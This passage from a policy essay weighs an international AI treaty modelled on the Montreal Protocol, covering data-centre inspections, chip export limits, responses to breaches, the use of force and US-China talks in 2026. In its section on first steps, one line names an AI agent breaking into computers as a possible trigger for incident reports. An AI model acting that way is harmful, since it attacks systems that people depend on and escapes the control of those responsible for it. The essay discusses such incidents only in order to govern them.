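American policy also lacks an exemption like the one in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which let a country escape the trade limits by obeying the rules. China cannot currently qualify for Nvidia's best chips by accepting inspections. The most advanced chip it can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. For chip supply to work as an incentive, the United States would have to relax some of its chip limits in return for verified compliance. That would be the hardest concession for Washington, because the limits are meant to preserve its lead.

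The Montreal Protocol's record suggests two further difficulties. Its parties considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided that a ban was impractical. AI models pose the same problem, since a customer usually cannot tell whether a developer trained a model on inspected chips. Secret training runs would also be harder to detect than illegal CFC use. When factories in eastern China illegally resumed using CFC-11 after 2012, scientists eventually detected the gas in the atmosphere. They published the first evidence in 2018, and emissions then fell. A secret training run releases no such gas, and detecting it several years late would be nearly useless.

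### Responses to a breach

Most breaches would probably be minor. ICAO's auditors recorded thousands of safety findings in 2025, many more than anyone would want to punish with sanctions. An AI treaty would need mild responses to mistakes and severe ones to a hidden data centre, in an order that everyone knew beforehand. One possible scheme is:

| Response | What triggers it | Who decides | Timing |
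|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A count, meter or satellite image does not match a declaration | Any party or the inspectors | Host answers within 48 hours |
| Inspection | The answer does not explain the mismatch | The inspectors | Entry within 24 hours |
| Loss of shared computing | The host refuses entry, or inspectors confirm a serious breach | The council, without the accused party's vote | Immediately |
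| Loss of chip supply | The host does not correct the breach | Nobody, unless the council votes to continue supply | After 30 days |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | The host expels inspectors or conceals a large cluster | The council or the chief inspector | At any time |

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification. In that time, the specimen data centre could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to break two of the four training bans compared earlier. It could break the strictest one within 48 hours. The host should therefore shut down the disputed chips while the question is open, which would also give it a reason to answer quickly.

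Loss of supply would take effect by default because suppliers might otherwise hesitate to lose sales or offend an ally. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took eight years to suspend Syria's voting rights. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a default to get around the veto in the UN Security Council. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China called the move invalid.

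Referral to the Security Council would add pressure on most countries but not on the United States and China, the two that matter most, because as permanent members either could veto measures against itself. If one broke the treaty, the other's main way to penalize it would be to stop complying too, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty. That threat deters cheating only if both governments prefer the treaty to unrestricted competition.

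### The use of force

MIRI's proposal relies on much stronger measures because a halt has to include everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. The proposal assumes that most governments would join willingly once they understood the risks, or in return for security and access to computing. Sanctions would pressure the rest. The coalition would suppress dangerous projects in any country, member or not, with a narrowly targeted military attack as a last resort.

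International law would make it difficult to use force against a country that has not joined the treaty. The treaty would not bind that country, and the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Nobody has tested whether a training run could justify self-defence. Governments would also be acting on uncertain evidence, because a suspicious building may be a cryptocurrency mine or a data centre doing permitted work.

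An attack could make the danger worse. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. A country whose data centre had been bombed might rebuild it underground, without inspectors. A nuclear-armed country might retaliate, particularly if the data centre also served its armed forces.

The target of sabotage by computer could mistake it for the start of a war, so this kind of sabotage may be less safe than it seems. In September 2026, security experts from the United States and China warned of a similar danger if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, because the other government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

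Scher and colleagues would reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept elsewhere. If that estimate is right, a credible threat of force may be proportionate. But the threat would be credible mainly when the United States and China acted together against a weaker country, and hardly credible when one of them broke the agreement. A standards treaty needs such a threat much less, because its members would not have stopped their own work in the belief that everyone else had stopped too. They would still lose some reassurance if an outsider refused inspections.

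### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

The United States has been building a group of supplier countries. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Anews reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology and the energy, transport and digital infrastructure behind advanced AI, and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. They will set up working groups on security and other subjects. Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

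The declaration is about securing supplies, and nothing in the reported text provides for inspections or limits on computing. But its signatories include South Korea, which has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands, which has ASML. If Taiwan, which was not among the first ten signatories, were included, such a group would control nearly all the supplies needed for a Montreal-style trade rule.

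At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted by ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it needed watching, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026).

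A day later, he told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's report confirms the remark but notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. India TV's *'China will take all of them'* quotes him as saying the arrangement would involve two countries because "there really is no third place". The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but would accept a deal with one. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, so he may have changed his position, but so far he has only made a spoken promise.

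Bessent gave more detail on one understanding from the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this understanding. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

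Xi has been more willing than Trump to propose international bodies and coordination, including the organisation China wants to base in Shanghai. China also argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and would probably raise that objection to any treaty that left American export controls in place. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, so it at least has officials who know how arms control works. The United States divides responsibility for AI among several agencies.

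### Did the November talks take place?

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the two presidents met in Washington that month, the White House said the countries would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

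On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then gave 27 November as the date of the next round. As of early December, there is no public confirmation that it took place. The presidents' meeting on 19 November was a separate event.

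Even a successful dialogue would be far from a treaty. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the planned US-China talks and incident channel would not restrain either country's AI work and include no way to verify or enforce compliance. She regards them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings.

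The proposals that the American and Chinese experts published in September are also narrower than some reports suggest. They concern military AI, and some news aggregators wrongly credit them with data-centre inspections and kill switches. The experts took part in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

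### What companies and their staff have asked for

In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly, but they support preparing for it. Their version would set thresholds for when automating AI research becomes dangerous, and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They also want faster development of technology that could verify agreements between countries that distrust each other.

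They recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time and negotiating leverage. This could help bring China to an agreement, but could also convince Chinese officials that the agreement was another way to keep them behind.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government criticises it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and nothing compels the companies to adopt them. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce useful specifications for a treaty annex, and Nvidia's presence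 would help with those for chips. But the companies would be drafting rules for their own inspection, so governments would need independent engineers to review the drafts.

### The main objections

Trump's complaint about "globalist regulation" is about sovereignty. A government that let foreign inspectors into its most important computing sites would lose some control over its economy and defence. The usual reply is that governments join treaties voluntarily and can leave, and that many already admit chemical or nuclear inspectors. A better reply for countries that depend on American chips is that a treaty would at least give them a say in the rules. Washington already requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, and none of them had a vote on that requirement. The United States would have more to give up, since it can now change the rules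 alone.

Inspections could also help spies. The technical designs described earlier would reduce this risk, but American companies would still have more to lose than Chinese ones because their models and chip designs are more valuable. China might worry about revealing how many smuggled chips it has, because an honest register would identify them by serial number. An amnesty for every chip declared by a certain date could make it easier for China to be honest, though the United States would have to forgive breaches of its export law.

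A cautious government might also refuse to let other states disable its chips, however carefully the treaty limited that power. A treaty could instead leave the host in sole control of every switch and allow the other parties only to confirm whether each one was open. The host could then restart the chips at any time, but not secretly. This is probably the better compromise for a first agreement between rivals.

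Large companies may welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. If meters, seals and audits cost $10 million per site, they would add 0.3 percent to the cost of $3 billion worth of chips at the specimen data centre, but 33 percent to the cost of a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Exempting small clusters and publicly funding shared equipment would help. Fist and colleagues warn that regulators could end up concentrating power in a few companies. Companies' self-interest can also build support for a treaty. Makers of CFC substitutes had a commercial reason to support the ozone treaty, and a cloud provider with inspected data centres might likewise want its competitors to meet the same standard.

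Finally, a treaty might help whoever broke it, depending on how much the honest parties give up. Under a complete halt, a country that cheated could overtake the others because they would have stopped developing new models. If China were six months behind, as Scher and colleagues suggest, about half a year of undetected work could bring it level, and any further work would put it ahead. Under a standards treaty, the honest parties would keep training new models, so a country that cheated would still have to outpace them. It could also have built the same models openly without a treaty. The objection is therefore strong against a halt and fairly weak against standards, although a standards treaty also prevents much less.

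### Two powers, a group of allies or everyone

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two leading developers and avoid the delays of a large conference. Their leaders already discuss AI with each other and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But the two countries' relations are fragile, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Other countries would also have reason to resent rules written by two powers, especially if those rules controlled their chip supply.

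The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration could adopt a common register, test location checks and require the same seals in new data centres without waiting for China. They also include several of the suppliers whose cooperation a trade rule would need. China might see the group as another attempt at containment and build a separate system. To reduce that risk, the group could publish its specifications and promise membership to any country that met them, much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with any country that obeyed the ozone rules.

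A universal forum such as the United Nations would give poorer countries the most influence and a treaty the most legitimacy. It would also be the slowest route, and a few governments can easily block a text that needs consensus, as in the talks on biological and autonomous weapons. A treaty can start with fewer members and become universal later. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could require its first members to account for so large a share of the world's AI chips that it could not take effect without both the United States and China.

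American law adds an obstacle to every kind of agreement. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. A president can make less formal agreements alone, but the next president can abandon them just as easily, as happened with the 2015 Iran deal. Early technical arrangements could survive with less political support if both sides found them useful.

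Allied countries could start on the register while the United States and China worked on incidents and on testing inspection equipment. This combination seems the most practical because neither effort would have to wait for the other. Both would need compatible definitions, or governments would have to negotiate everything again to combine the two later.

### Steps available now

The incident channel is the closest to happening. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and probably appoint technical staff. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as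 an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is reasonable for a full account but too slow for an attack that another government might misread within minutes. The countries could agree to send an immediate alert that an incident is under way and a detailed report some days later.

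Officials must also be willing to answer a hotline. Chinese officials refused American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not speak to Washington until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. The agreement could let technical staff on both sides confirm basic facts without asking their leaders first. A crisis can also speed up negotiations, as when governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

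Testing before release is another possible subject for talks between the US and China. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could exchange test methods without exchanging models, so the exchange would reveal few secrets, but it would not teach either side how to check a data centre.

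The United States and China could do joint research on verification without either government accepting a limit on AI. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare ways of estimating its size. The experiment helped the two governments agree on stronger checks for a treaty they had signed in 1974, and they ratified it in 1990. The United States and China could run a similar test at two small data centres that held no secrets. Each side would install meters and seals at the other's site, and the hosts would then try to hide a training run or move some chips unnoticed. After a few months, both governments would learn which devices the other could defeat.
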